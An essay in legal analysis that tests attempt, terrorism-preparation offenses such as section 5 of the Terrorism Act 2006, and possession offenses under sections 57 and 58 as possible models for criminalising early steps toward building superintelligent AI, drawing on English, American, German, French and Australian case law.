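# Preparatory and Possession Offenses as Models for a Criminal Ban on Precursor AI Development

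## What the law of attempt requires and where it fits AI development badly

Criminal law deals mostly with people who have already done harm, but some offenses can be completed much earlier. A person commits a standalone preparatory offense by taking an early step, such as preparing a terrorist attack, and a possession offense by having a specified thing, such as an unlicensed gun. Prosecutors can prove either offense without showing that anyone was harmed or that the accused had yet tried to cause harm.

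In 2026 politicians in Britain and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities or could overpower human authorities. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. It is unlikely to pass because private members' bills very rarely become law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The question of how to design such a ban remains whether or not the bills pass. One way to stop superintelligence before it exists would be a training offense, which would make it a crime to train an AI system beyond specified parameters, such as a fixed amount of computation.

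The general offense of attempt already lets prosecutors charge people who set out to commit a crime and do not finish it. It would probably work badly against a company on its way to building a forbidden system because of what the prosecution has to prove. If it worked well, a legislature could ban the system and leave the earlier stages to existing law.

### Conduct, fault and unfinished crimes

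Most serious crimes have two parts. The conduct element is what the accused must have done. The fault element is the state of mind that must have gone with it, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The Law Commission's *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009), a report by the official body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, divides the conduct element into the conduct itself, any consequence that must follow from it, and the circumstances in which it must take place. Conduct can be as little as a state of affairs, such as possessing a controlled drug.

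Inchoate offenses are crimes that people commit on the way to another crime, whether or not they complete it. In England they include attempting a crime, conspiring with others to commit it, and encouraging or assisting someone else to commit it. The Law Commission justifies them by arguing that if there are reasons to prohibit murder, there are also reasons to prohibit attempts at it. It gives the example of two people who set fire to a man's house at night to kill him, unaware that he has already died. They are guilty of attempted murder, even though it was impossible to murder him.

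In English law, section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes a person guilty of attempt if, with intent to commit an offense, they do an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. With a few exceptions, the section applies only to indictable offenses, broadly those serious enough for a jury trial in the Crown Court. At such a trial, the judge first rules on whether the evidence could show an act beyond mere preparation. If it could, the jury decides whether the accused did such an act.

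Intent covers whatever the accused was aiming at, and a jury may also infer it where the accused foresaw a result as virtually certain. The Law Commission imagines a man who plants a bomb on an aeroplane to claim on an insurance policy, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. If the bomb fails to go off, he ought to be guilty of attempted murder even though he had no wish to kill anyone. Awareness of a mere risk of death would not be enough. Attempt can require a stricter mental state than the completed crime. A person who intends only serious injury and kills is guilty of murder, while attempted murder requires an intent to kill. Courts accept recklessness only about the surrounding circumstances of an offense, and they do so when it would also be enough for the full crime.

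### Where preparation ends: *R v Geddes*

Parliament left the courts to work out what "more than merely preparatory" means, and the decision that most troubled the Law Commission was *R v Geddes* (1996). Gary Geddes, aged 29, went into the toilets of a school with which he had no connection. As he left, he discarded a rucksack containing a large knife, some rope and a roll of masking tape. The prosecution argued that he had been lying in wait for a boy to capture and restrain, and charged him with attempted false imprisonment (false imprisonment is the crime of unlawfully holding someone captive). The trial judge ruled that his conduct came close enough to the intended crime to count as an attempt, and the jury convicted him.

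The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to LawTeacher's student case summary, *R v Geddes* (2018), Geddes's intention was clear, but he had made no contact with any pupil, and packing a bag and waiting in a toilet were preparation for the crime. The court found that he had "only got [himself] ready" to commit the offense and had not "actually tried" to commit it.

The Law Commission thought the reasoning in *Geddes* was wrong. It described a would-be strangler who creeps up behind his victim and takes his hands out of his pockets, but is grabbed by a police officer before he strikes. It argued that under *Geddes* he is not guilty of attempted murder, because he has not begun to strangle anyone. Other courts have been more willing to convict. In 2003 the Court of Appeal upheld a conviction for attempted rape where the attacker had grabbed a woman and forced her against a fence.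 In *Christopher John Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010), two High Court judges suggested asking whether the conduct was close enough to the final act to count, as a matter of common sense, as part of carrying out the plan. That test would arguably cover a man lying in wait, but their decision did not depend on it. Nor did it overrule *Geddes*, which LawTeacher still described as good law in March 2026. A prosecutor in England therefore cannot be sure how strict a court will be.

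### The American "substantial step"

The Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute that many state legislatures have drawn on, puts the line earlier. Under its section on attempt, which Open Casebook reprints as *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, the test is whether the accused purposely took a "substantial step" in a course of conduct he planned to end in the crime. The step must be "strongly corroborative" of his criminal purpose, so the step itself must help confirm what he intended.

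The code then lists conduct that a judge may not rule legally insufficient if it strongly corroborates the criminal purpose. The list includes lying in wait for a victim, scouting the planned location, entering a building unlawfully, and having materials at or near the scene that serve no lawful purpose there. Geddes's behavior fits several of these descriptions, and an American jury applying the code could probably have convicted him. A textbook section, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, describes the code as shifting attention from what the accused had left to do to what he had already done. The rationale is that someone who purposefully takes steps toward a crime is dangerous enough for the state to intervene, even when the crime is still some way off.

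Drawing the line for attempt earlier makes a prosecution depend more on evidence of purpose. The tools of AI development are much easier to explain innocently than rope and tape in a school toilet, so they are weaker evidence of purpose.

### What an AI developer does

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Developers don't write the weights by hand but produce them in a training run, which can last weeks or months for the largest models. During the run, computers repeatedly pass enormous quantities of data through the model, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It differs from the capacity of the machines,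 which is the number of operations they can perform per second. The British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, uses "compute" in the sense of capacity. When the run ends, the developer has a file of weights that it can copy, put to work or train further. Before the run, the developer buys or rents specialized chips, collects data, does a great deal of programming and carries out many smaller trial runs.

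### Five difficulties

Suppose a legislature has made it a crime to develop superintelligence and has done nothing else. Investigators find a company that seems to have made substantial progress toward it, and prosecutors charge the company's leaders with an attempt. Such a charge is plausible because the American bill would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. The prosecution would face five difficulties.

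1. Most of the work is preparation. A company that has built the data center, bought the chips, gathered the data and finished its trial runs has, on the reasoning in *Geddes*, only got itself ready. Openly declaring the aim would not change this. In *Mason v Director of Public Prosecutions*, a man reported to the police that someone had threatened him with a knife and taken his car as he opened its door. The police suspected that he had been drinking and arrested him, and he admitted that he had intended to drive. The High Court nevertheless quashed his conviction for attempting to drive with excess alcohol, because what he had done was still preparatory. Starting the decisive training run looks much more like carrying out a plan, but by then the authorities might have only weeks in which to act, and the developer itself may not know beforehand which run will turn out to be decisive. The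 Model Penal Code reaches further back, yet chips and data centers have so many lawful uses that owning them corroborates very little.

2. The developer may not intend the forbidden result. A company may be aiming at a better commercial product and see superintelligence as something that could happen along the way. Seeing that risk and going ahead might be reckless, but it is not intent. Prosecutors could fall back on foresight only by proving that the company's leaders thought superintelligence virtually certain to result, and developers often cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have.

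3. The legislature must define the completed crime. An attempt is always an attempt to commit some offense, so where building superintelligence is lawful, trying to build it is lawful too. Once the offense exists, its definition controls what the accused must have intended. ControlAI's bill, for example, refers to a system's capabilities to neutralize or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. On a charge of attempt a jury would have to decide whether the accused meant to build something with those capabilities, when no such system existed for anyone to examine.

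4. The accused may say that the result was impossible, because no method then available could have produced superintelligence. English statute already rejects this as a defense to attempt: under section 1(2) of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person may be guilty even though the facts make the full crime impossible.

5. The accused may stop partway, for instance by halting a training run when tests reveal dangerous abilities. The Model Penal Code gives a defense to a person who abandons the crime completely and voluntarily, while section 1 of the English Act contains no such defense for someone who has already gone beyond mere preparation.

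Courts could ease the first of these difficulties. The Law Commission observed that the wording of the 1981 Act is flexible enough for judges to treat earlier acts as attempts when the intended harm is more serious, and the harm that the superintelligence bills describe is about as serious as any. But the Commission was describing what courts may be doing, "consciously or otherwise", and a company could not tell from this when its work would become criminal.

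Intent is harder to stretch, especially when a plan is conditional. A company might say that it will build superintelligence only if it first finds a way to control it. In the late 1970s, the Court of Appeal decided in a case about a hold-all in a parked van that a person who means to steal only if he finds something worth stealing has no present intention to steal. Later judges avoided this result by letting prosecutors word the charge differently. The House of Lords has taken a firmer view of conspiracy, treating people who agree to rob a bank if the coast is clear as having agreed to rob it. The Law Commission recommended writing the same approach into the law of attempt. According to the web page for its *Conspiracy and Attempts* project, the government accepted the recommendations but will not implement them, so the company could still argue that its conditional plan was not a present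 intention.

Since AI companies are groups of people, a prosecutor might prefer to charge conspiracy. The offense is the agreement itself, so no one needs to have gone beyond preparation, or even begun it. The Law Commission points out that two people who agree to kill a third are guilty even if the intended victim dies of natural causes before they do anything. Conspiracy would therefore remove the difficulty over preparation, but it would do little for the other problems, because a team that has agreed to build a better commercial model has not agreed to build superintelligence. The conspirators must also have a specific offense in mind. The government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* identify this as a gap in both attempt and conspiracy, which do not cover a general intention to carry out terrorism. Section 5 of that Act fills the gap with a separate offense of preparing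 terrorist acts.

### The general offense that England did not adopt

A broader solution would be to criminalize all preparation. The Law Commission made a proposal that sounded similar in October 2007, when it suggested replacing attempt with two offenses that would carry the same maximum penalty. A new, narrower "attempt" would apply to people who had reached the last act needed for the crime. "Criminal preparation" would apply to people who, like Geddes, had begun to carry out their plan but had not reached the last act. The Commission suspected that the name of the existing offense was the problem. In ordinary speech, attempting something means trying to do it, and some judges had read the 1981 Act as if only trying would count.

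The Law Commission wanted the two offenses together to cover only the ground that, in its view, Parliament had meant the 1981 Act to cover. A person who bought a knife, intending to store it for some days and then kill someone with it, would still have committed neither offense. By the same reasoning, neither would a developer who had bought chips for a training run planned for the following year. Even a general offense of criminal preparation would therefore have missed most of the work that leads up to superintelligence.

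Few of those who replied to the consultation liked the idea. The Police Federation and the Association of Chief Police Officers supported it, but the Crown Prosecution Service, the Criminal Bar Association and the Council of Her Majesty's Circuit Judges did not. One fear was that courts would interpret "preparation" too broadly, just as some had interpreted "attempt" too narrowly, and so criminalize people whom nobody had meant to catch. The legal scholar J. Rogers argued instead that the proposal did not go far enough. He favored an offense for anyone with a settled intention to commit a crime who had done something that both contributed to it and corroborated the intention. That might well have covered the purchaser of the knife. The Law Commission rejected his scheme, in part because it required a different meaning of intent from the one used in the rest of the criminal law.

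The objection that did persuade the Law Commission was practical. Courts had read the existing offense broadly more often than narrowly, and where a narrow reading left a gap, Parliament could close it with a specific offense. Parliament had already done this after *Geddes*, when section 63 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 made it a crime to trespass with intent to commit a sexual offense. In its final report, published in December 2009, the Commission abandoned its proposed offense of criminal preparation and left the definition of attempt unchanged.

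The Law Commission also endorsed a point that another scholar, C. M. V. Clarkson, had made in favor of separate offenses. He argued that the criminal law should be extended into preparation only after a thorough inquiry into whether the extension is necessary, and that this inquiry is easier when the legislature considers one kind of conduct and one clearly defined harm. The Commission therefore left Parliament to create new preparation offenses for particular contexts as the need arose.

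## Preparing with a criminal intention: the terrorism model

Parliament had already created a very wide offense of this kind when the Law Commission reported in 2009. Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*, which followed the London bombings of July 2005, makes it a crime to prepare acts of terrorism. A court can impose a life sentence under the section on someone who has never hurt, threatened or approached anybody. A legislature that wanted to punish early steps toward superintelligence could borrow most of the wording and change the forbidden aim.

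### What section 5 requires

The conduct element is "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". Parliament set no minimum and listed no examples. The conduct does not have to help confirm the person's purpose, whereas a "substantial step" under the Model Penal Code does. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, noted in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025) that even writing out a plan counts.

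The fault element is an intention to commit acts of terrorism or to help someone else commit them. This is a further intent, meaning an intention to bring about something beyond the criminal conduct itself. Burglary often works the same way. A person who enters a house as a trespasser, intending to steal, is a burglar even if he leaves with nothing. The intention matters far more under section 5, however, because the conduct can be as innocent as buying a rucksack, while trespassing is wrong whatever the trespasser intends. The prosecution must also show that the conduct was preparation for the intended acts. A man planning a bombing does not commit the offense by buying groceries unless they are for the bombing.

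Hall divides the legal definition of terrorism into three parts. First, there must be the use or threat of serious violence, serious damage to property, danger to another person's life, a serious risk to public health or safety, or serious interference with an electronic system. Second, the use or threat must be designed to influence a government or an international organization, or to intimidate the public or a section of it. Third, its purpose must be to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

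The accused must intend something that meets this definition, but under subsection (2) he can have in mind a particular act, acts of a particular description, or terrorism in general. The Court of Appeal in *R v Kahar* (2016) described the necessary state of mind as a specific intent that may still be "general in nature". Someone who has decided to commit terrorist violence and has started collecting equipment is therefore guilty before he has chosen a target, a date or a method.

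Section 5 also covers someone who prepares alone. Previously, he could not be convicted of conspiracy, because he had made no agreement, or of attempt, because he was still only preparing. The government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* give the example of someone who has items he could use for terrorism, "even if not immediately", and the necessary intention. If Gary Geddes had gone into the school toilets to prepare a terrorist attack, he would have been guilty as soon as he packed his rucksack. The Law Commission's imaginary knife buyer would also be guilty if he planned the killing as an act of terrorism.

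Prosecutors can also use section 5 where another offense already covers the conduct. In *Kahar*, a barrister for one of the offenders asked the Court of Appeal to say that prosecutors should consider other charges first and keep section 5 for the cases Parliament had in mind when it extended the law. The court declined. It said that the ordinary meaning of the words was wide enough to cover conduct that might otherwise count as conspiracy or even attempt, whatever Parliament's purpose had been, and that the choice of charge generally belonged to the prosecutor.

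### How early the conduct can be

*Kahar* was mainly about sentencing. Five judges heard six offenders' cases together to give trial courts guidance. The Court of Appeal had declined to give such guidance in *R v. Khan & ors* (2013), and thought that even the Sentencing Council, which writes sentencing guidelines, would find the task extremely difficult because section 5 is so broad.

The judges in *Kahar* started from the sentence the offender would have received for carrying out the intended act. The offense would generally be more serious the closer he had come to completing that act. They sorted offenders into six levels, and the lowest was for a person "who never sets out", as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) reported. Someone who prepares to join a fight abroad can therefore be guilty without leaving home. The same report described draft guidelines that would treat the least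 serious cases, including plans with little or no chance of succeeding, more severely than *Kahar* had.

Other offenders convicted under section 5 have gone much further. Sarwar and Ahmed spent six months in Syria, where they had traveled to assist Al-Nusra, an armed group fighting President Assad's government. They trained with weapons and carried them on patrol close to the fighting, but took no part in combat. Each received an extended sentence of 17 years and 8 months, according to the case summary *Sarwar and Another v Regina*. The court reduced each sentence on appeal to 15 years and 3 months, of which 10 years and 3 months was the custodial term, according to the International Crimes Database. The same offense therefore covers both a man on armed patrol in a war zone and a man who has packed for a journey he never makes, and the difference in their conduct affects only the sentence.

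### Proving what someone intends

Since almost any conduct can qualify, most of the argument at trial is likely to be about intent. In *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* (2021), David Lowe, a former police officer who now researches terrorism law, described two cases in which the evidence was strong.

Safiyya Shaikh, a supporter of Islamic State, planned to blow herself up in St Paul's Cathedral in London. She stayed at a hotel nearby and photographed and filmed the cathedral's layout and security. She befriended people who turned out to be undercover officers and told them she intended to plant bombs under the dome and in the hotel, put on a suicide vest and kill as many people as possible. She pleaded guilty. The judge accepted that her mental health and vulnerability counted in her favor, and in 2020 he sentenced her to life imprisonment with a minimum term of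 14 years.

Jack Renshaw, a neo-Nazi, bought a machete to murder the MP Rosie Cooper at a social event. Afterwards he meant to take hostages in a pub, demand that a detective who had investigated him come to the scene, and kill her too. He boasted about his plan to other members of National Action, a banned far-right group. He pleaded guilty and in 2019 received a life sentence with a minimum term of 20 years.

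Tourists photograph St Paul's every day, and people buy machetes to clear undergrowth. These acts were criminal because of the purpose that Shaikh and Renshaw had described to other people. When a suspect has been more discreet, Lowe advises investigators to look for a pattern in the extremist material he downloads, the people he communicates with, what he posts, and the objects he keeps. Lowe adds that they must be careful, because freedom of expression protects some extremist material.

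Hall is more doubtful about this sort of evidence, which investigators call "mindset material". He wrote that concluding from it that a person acted for a cause is "always something of an inferential jump", because people read things that do not persuade them. Someone who collects material about famous terrorists may be interested in the violence rather than the cause. The inference is safer if the collector has added comments showing that he has adopted the cause. Prosecutors told Hall that they have most trouble where the material points to several contradictory ideologies or where there is none at all. He also warned that many young people boast online about violence but very few commit it.

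The legal scholars Jacqueline Hodgson and Victor Tadros had made a more basic objection in *How to Make a Terrorist Out of Nothing* (2009). They argued that acts innocuous in themselves become criminal through an intention that other people infer. This reasoning can easily become circular. Police who suspect a man because of what he reads may see his purchase of a rucksack as preparation, and then treat the rucksack as further evidence of his intention.

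The usual reply is that the prosecution must still prove the intention beyond reasonable doubt. A jury must acquit a person who bought fertilizer if it thinks he may have wanted it for his garden. Juries infer intent in ordinary cases too, for example when they decide whether someone who took a bicycle meant to return it. The reply is correct about the law, but in the bicycle case the owner has lost a bicycle, whereas under section 5 there may be no independent sign that anything is wrong. A jury that is mistaken about intent can therefore convict a wholly innocent person of terrorism. Hall supports extending the model but acknowledges that it gives the authorities "major power" because it depends on police, prosecutors and juries not making terrible mistakes about what someone intended.

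### Limits in Germany, France and Australia

Other countries punish preparation for terrorism, and courts in Germany and France have limited how far such laws may go. Section 89a of the German Criminal Code covers the preparation of a serious violent offense endangering the state. Unlike section 5, it lists the kinds of preparation that count, such as weapons training and obtaining explosives. German law often treats a person as intending a result if he sees it as possible and accepts it. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice held that this was not enough for section 89a, and that the accused must be firmly resolved to commit the violent act, although he need not have settled the details. The judges thought that without this requirement the offense would cover conduct too remote from any harm to be constitutional.

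The French offense of preparing an individual terrorist act applied only if the accused possessed, sought, obtained or made objects or substances dangerous to others and also did something else on a statutory list, such as scouting a location or training with weapons. In decision 2017-625 QPC, the Constitutional Council struck out the word "seek". Parliament had not specified which acts could amount to seeking, and the word allowed courts to punish acts that did not in themselves show a will to prepare an attack. The Council added that the preparatory acts could not be the only proof of the accused's intention, but had to corroborate it. This rule addresses the circular reasoning about the rucksack.

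Australian law is closer to section 5. Faheem Lodhi, a Sydney architect, had asked a chemical supplier about materials he could use to make explosives. In *Lodhi* (2006) the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal rejected the argument that the prosecution had to identify a settled plan. The court reasoned that Parliament had deliberately created offenses for people who had not yet decided exactly what they would do. A jury later convicted Lodhi, and he received 20 years for the inquiry to the supplier. In France, seeking the chemicals would not have been enough for a conviction after 2017.

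The German court limited the fault element by requiring a firm resolve, while the French Council mainly limited the conduct element. Requiring a firm resolve protects people who are still making up their minds, but a jury still has to infer that resolve. The French limit is easier to check, since a person either has the dangerous material or does not. It works only if the material is dangerous enough for a jury to infer intention from possessing it, which would be a problem with computer chips.

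### Hall's proposal and the government's promise

Britain is now preparing to apply the same model outside terrorism. In July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport and attempted to murder ten other people. Prosecutors had no evidence that he was trying to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so his crimes did not legally count as terrorism. The government asked Hall whether the law needed to change.

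Hall advised against widening the definition of terrorism, partly because that would expose people who were plainly not terrorists to prosecution. But he found "a real and not theoretical gap" in the law for people who plan mass killings alone. Suppose police raid a house and find careful handwritten plans for a massacre, which the writer has shown to nobody. If he was pursuing an ideological cause, he has committed an offense under section 5. If two people had agreed on the plan, they would be guilty of conspiracy to murder. If he was acting alone and simply wanted to kill people, he has committed no offense by making the plans.

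In March 2025 Hall therefore recommended that the government consider a new offense, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, for anyone who intends to kill at least two people and "engages in any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The conduct element comes from section 5, and only the intention is new. Hall acknowledged that the need to prove terrorism, and not just intended violence, had been "some sort of safeguard" against criminalizing too much. His proposal replaces that requirement with an intention that a jury can readily understand. He had rejected looser phrases, such as violence "clearly intended to terrorise", because nobody could turn them into precise statutory language.

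In July 2025, Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, committed the government to creating a new offense (Siddique, *New offence to cover attacks planned by nonterrorists*, 2025). According to The Independent, it would let police arrest suspects based on preparatory steps such as research. Her successor, Mahmood, told MPs on April 13, 2026 that the government would introduce legislation as soon as parliamentary time allowed (*The Southport Inquiry*). The following month, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which sets out the government's legislative plans, linked the government's response to Southport to a National Security Bill.

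The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), published in July, promised legislation in the current session of Parliament to criminalize planning a mass casualty attack. The UK Parliament has since passed a law with a similar name to the promised bill, the *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026), but it serves a different purpose and began as a bill on bodies involved in "foreign power threat activity". Ghazi's *What is Before Parliament?* (2026) explained that the current session started on May 13 and that sessions usually last about a year. A government bill that is unfinished when the session ends is lost unless MPs agree to carry it over.

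Queensland's government made a similar proposal after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025. The Queensland Parliament's *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns out of the Hands of Terrorists* (2026) gives the attack as the background to the bill. Doolan (2026), a government member, described a new offense of preparing or planning an attack likely to cause death or grievous bodily harm. On her description, the seriousness of the offense depends on the attack's likely effects, while in Hall's version it depends on whether the planner intends to kill.

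### An equivalent for superintelligence

An AI offense on the same pattern would apply to anyone who, intending to develop superintelligence or to assist another to develop it, engages in any conduct in preparation for doing so.

This model would remove the first difficulty with attempt, that most of the work is preparation. Ordering chips or leasing land for a data center with the forbidden intention would complete the crime. Investigators would not need to wait for the decisive training run or predict which run it would be.

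A standalone preparatory offense would also remove part of the third difficulty, the need to define the completed crime. Unlike attempt, it can exist even if the legislature has not made building superintelligence a crime. As in *Lodhi*, the accused would not need a final plan, so prosecutors would not have to prove which design or training method the company had chosen. But the statute would still have to define superintelligence, because the jury must know what the accused is supposed to have intended. Hall could solve his version of this problem by specifying the killing of two people, which everyone understands, but a superintelligence is harder to define because nobody has seen one yet.

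#### A lab that announces the goal

Some companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has the goal in its name. Such a company looks easy to prosecute under the model offense, since its public statements would be evidence of its intention, as Renshaw's boasts were of his. Hall thinks a terrorist purpose must be substantial but need not be the only or even the main one, although he knew of no court decision on the point. A court would probably treat an intention to build superintelligence the same way, so a company could be convicted even if it also wanted to make money.

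Good motives would not help a defendant much either. Sarwar and Ahmed argued that they had been supporting a noble cause in Syria, but the court refused to reduce their sentences on that ground. In *Kahar* the Court of Appeal confirmed that a just cause is irrelevant to sentence in terrorism cases. By analogy, a company that wanted superintelligence to cure diseases would still intend to develop it.

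The offense could cover people outside the company. The judges in *Kahar* named people who provide finance as one of two common types of offender who assist others. An investor who bought shares to help a lab reach superintelligence would commit the AI offense as soon as they made the purchase, and an engineer might commit it by accepting a job there. A chip supplier's position would be less clear, because knowing a customer's goal does not always amount to intending to help achieve it.

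Even the lab that announces its goal has several defenses, and all of them concern intent:

- Its leaders may say that the announcement was marketing. Founders have good commercial reasons to exaggerate their ambitions, and a jury would have to separate a real plan from a boast, which Hall found so hard with violent talk online.
- They may have meant something else by the word. A company that calls a very good assistant "superintelligence" does not necessarily intend to build a system that could overpower a government.
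- They may say that they will go ahead only if they can first make the system safe. Under the German test this might well fall short of a firm resolve, and in English law the treatment of conditional intentions is unsettled.

A company could also stop talking about superintelligence, and the offense would give the most candid developers the strongest reason to do so. Terrorists hide their plans too, but the public is worse off when AI companies do so, because regulators and outside researchers rely partly on what the companies disclose.

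The terrorism model would also treat a developer that changed its mind harshly. The crime is complete at the first preparatory step, so halting a training run after alarming tests would not undo it. The Court of Appeal explained that, under section 5, voluntary disengagement may at most reduce the sentence. A legislature could add a defense for developers that stop, and it would have good reason to, since it wants them to stop.

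#### A lab that denies it

Suppose a second company buys the same chips, builds the same data center and plans a training run of the same size. Its leaders say they are making a better commercial product and have no interest in superintelligence. A company with either aim would make these purchases, so they are not evidence of which aim it has. French law requires preparatory acts to corroborate the intention, so the prosecution would probably fail unless investigators found stronger evidence of that intention.

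Prosecutors would have to look for a corporate equivalent of mindset material in emails, investor presentations and internal chat. A large company produces a great deal of this, and its employees disagree. One engineer may write that the next model will outthink every human, another that it will barely improve, and a third may be joking. Terrorism prosecutors described a similarly confusing picture to Hall, but in a case against a company the prosecution must also show whose intention counts.

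The denial may also be true. If the leaders are aiming at a better product, they do not intend superintelligence and have committed no offense, even if they think it is fairly likely to result. That outcome makes sense for terrorism. A knife in a rucksack is dangerous mainly because of what its owner means to do with it, so without the intention there is usually little to prevent. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, however, worry that the system could be dangerous whatever its developers intended. If they are right, a company that builds it by accident is as much of a threat as one that builds it deliberately, but the model offense covers only deliberate development.

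If the fault element were lowered from intention to recklessness, the offense could cover a lab that denies intending to build superintelligence, but it would have almost no limits. Section 5 can cover "any conduct" without criminalizing many people because so few intend to commit terrorism. Many people in the AI industry, however, think their work might contribute to superintelligence. If knowingly taking that risk without justification were enough, a researcher could commit the offense by ordering a single chip. A legislature that did not require proof of intent would have to define the prohibited conduct much more precisely.

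## Possessing or making a dangerous thing: from terrorist articles to AI image generators

A law can define the conduct more precisely by making it a crime to possess a certain kind of object. Prosecutors then have to show that the accused had the object and, for some offenses, something about why they had it, but they don't need to reconstruct a plan. For a forbidden AI model, the object would be its weights, which can be stored on a disk like any other file.

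In English law a person possesses something if he controls it and knows that he has it. He can control it without holding it, so the owner of a gun in a rented storage unit possesses the gun. A traveler does not possess a packet that a stranger has slipped into her bag unnoticed. Control is harder to determine for computer files. In *R v Porter* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that a man no longer possessed images he had deleted if he could not recover them, even though the data were still on his hard disk. A person can know that he has a thing without knowing what it is, and possession offenses vary in how much he must know about it.

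The simplest design is to criminalize possession for a purpose that the prosecution must prove. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, introduced an offense of possessing a bladed article with intent to use unlawful violence. Like the offense of preparing terrorist acts, it requires a further intent, but it covers a much narrower range of conduct. An offense of possessing advanced chips with intent to train superintelligence would follow this pattern, and a company that denied the intent would be just as hard to convict.

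Two other designs relieve the prosecution of some or all of that work. One is possession in suspicious circumstances, where the prosecution must show good reason to suspect a bad purpose. The other is possession of a thing that the legislature has banned for what it is. Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) guidance lists several British examples of the second kind, including indecent photographs of children and manuals on how to abuse them. Sections 57 and 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 show how differently the two designs work.

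### Suspicious circumstances: section 57

A person commits an offense under section 57 if he possesses an article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion that he has it for a purpose connected with committing, preparing or instigating an act of terrorism. He has a defense if he proves that he had no such purpose. Section 118 of the Act softens this reverse burden. Once he has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, the prosecution must disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

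Almost any object can be an article, including stored information. Judiciary NI, the website of the courts in Northern Ireland, records that a Belfast judge convicted Abbas Boutrab under section 57 of possessing 25 computer discs containing text, photographs and diagrams. According to the law reporting body ICLR, the Court of Appeal in London held in 2007 that a notebook of mortar instructions and a code for listing explosive components and locations were also articles. A file of model weights would therefore not be exempt merely because it is information.

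The words "connected with" could have made the offense very broad. Five young men, four of them students at Bradford University and one an Essex schoolboy, met through online chatrooms used by extremist recruiters, and police found them with extremist material. A jury convicted them under section 57. On appeal, according to the New Law Journal, they mainly argued that the offense required a direct connection between the article and an intended act of terrorism.

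The Court of Appeal agreed in *R v Zafar* (2008). According to a note of the Times law report in the Inner Temple Library's *Regina v Zafar* (2008), the circumstances must raise a reasonable suspicion that the accused intended the article itself to be used for committing, preparing or instigating terrorism. The court quashed the convictions because there was too little evidence that the men meant to act on the material, according to the New Law Journal's *Appeal courts clears men of "thought crimes"* (2008). Someone who owns propaganda and sympathizes with it might arouse suspicion, but the suspicion has to be about what he means to do with it.

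A legislature could copy section 57 and make it a crime to possess advanced chips in circumstances giving rise to a reasonable suspicion that the owner intends to train superintelligence with them. Police could act early, and an owner who offered no explanation would risk conviction. But this kind of offense works best against people who have no plausible explanation for what they were doing, and AI companies nearly always have one. A large company could quickly produce evidence of a commercial purpose. The prosecution would then have to disprove that purpose beyond reasonable doubt, which is little easier than proving intent in the first place.

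### Information banned for its kind: section 58

Section 58 covers anyone who collects or records information of a kind likely to help someone commit or prepare a terrorist act, or who has a document or record containing such information. In 2019 Parliament extended the section to viewing such material online. Having a "reasonable excuse" is a defense.

In February 2008, on the day it decided *Zafar*, the Court of Appeal also read section 58 narrowly, bringing it close to section 57. According to the case summary *K v Regina*, the court held in *R v K* that the information had to be of a kind that would raise a reasonable suspicion that someone intended to use it for terrorism. The court also accepted nearly any purpose other than terrorism as an excuse.

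Two defendants tested that reading. While in prison, G had collected information and drawn up plans for bombing a local army center, and he said he did it to upset the prison staff. J had pleaded guilty to four counts under section 58. After *R v K* he withdrew the pleas, and the trial judge ruled that if J raised a reasonable excuse, the prosecution would have to prove a terrorist purpose (5KBW's *R v G R v J*, a note by a set of barristers' chambers, sets out this history).

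The House of Lords rejected the mild reading in *R v G and R v J* (2009). The prosecution must prove that the accused had control of a record containing information likely to give practical help to a terrorist, knew he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained (quoted in a European Court of Human Rights decision reproduced on the Swedish legal website lagen.nu). It does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. The judges thought *R v K* had wrongly treated the defenses in the two sections as much the same, when their language was "completely different", according to the solicitors' association LCCSA's summary, *R v G : R v J* (2009).

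A person can therefore be guilty of a terrorism offense even if nobody thinks he is a terrorist. Jacqueline Hodgson and Victor Tadros criticized this decision in 2009. The main protection for the accused is the limit on what kind of information the offense covers. The Court of Appeal restated the offense in *R v AY* (2010), saying that the document must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". A railway timetable might help a bomber, but it also helps passengers, so having one is not a crime.

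The defense of reasonable excuse provides the rest of the protection. The excuse must be objectively reasonable. The Lords held that neither mental illness nor a wish to "wind up" prison officers could qualify (Inner Temple Library's *R v G; R v J* (2009)). Working to overthrow a tyranny is no excuse either (LCCSA's *R v F* (2007)). Intending to use the information to defend other people lawfully might be reasonable, and a judge should normally leave the question to the jury (LCCSA's *R v AY* (2010)). Amendments in 2019 made clear that journalism and academic research also count.

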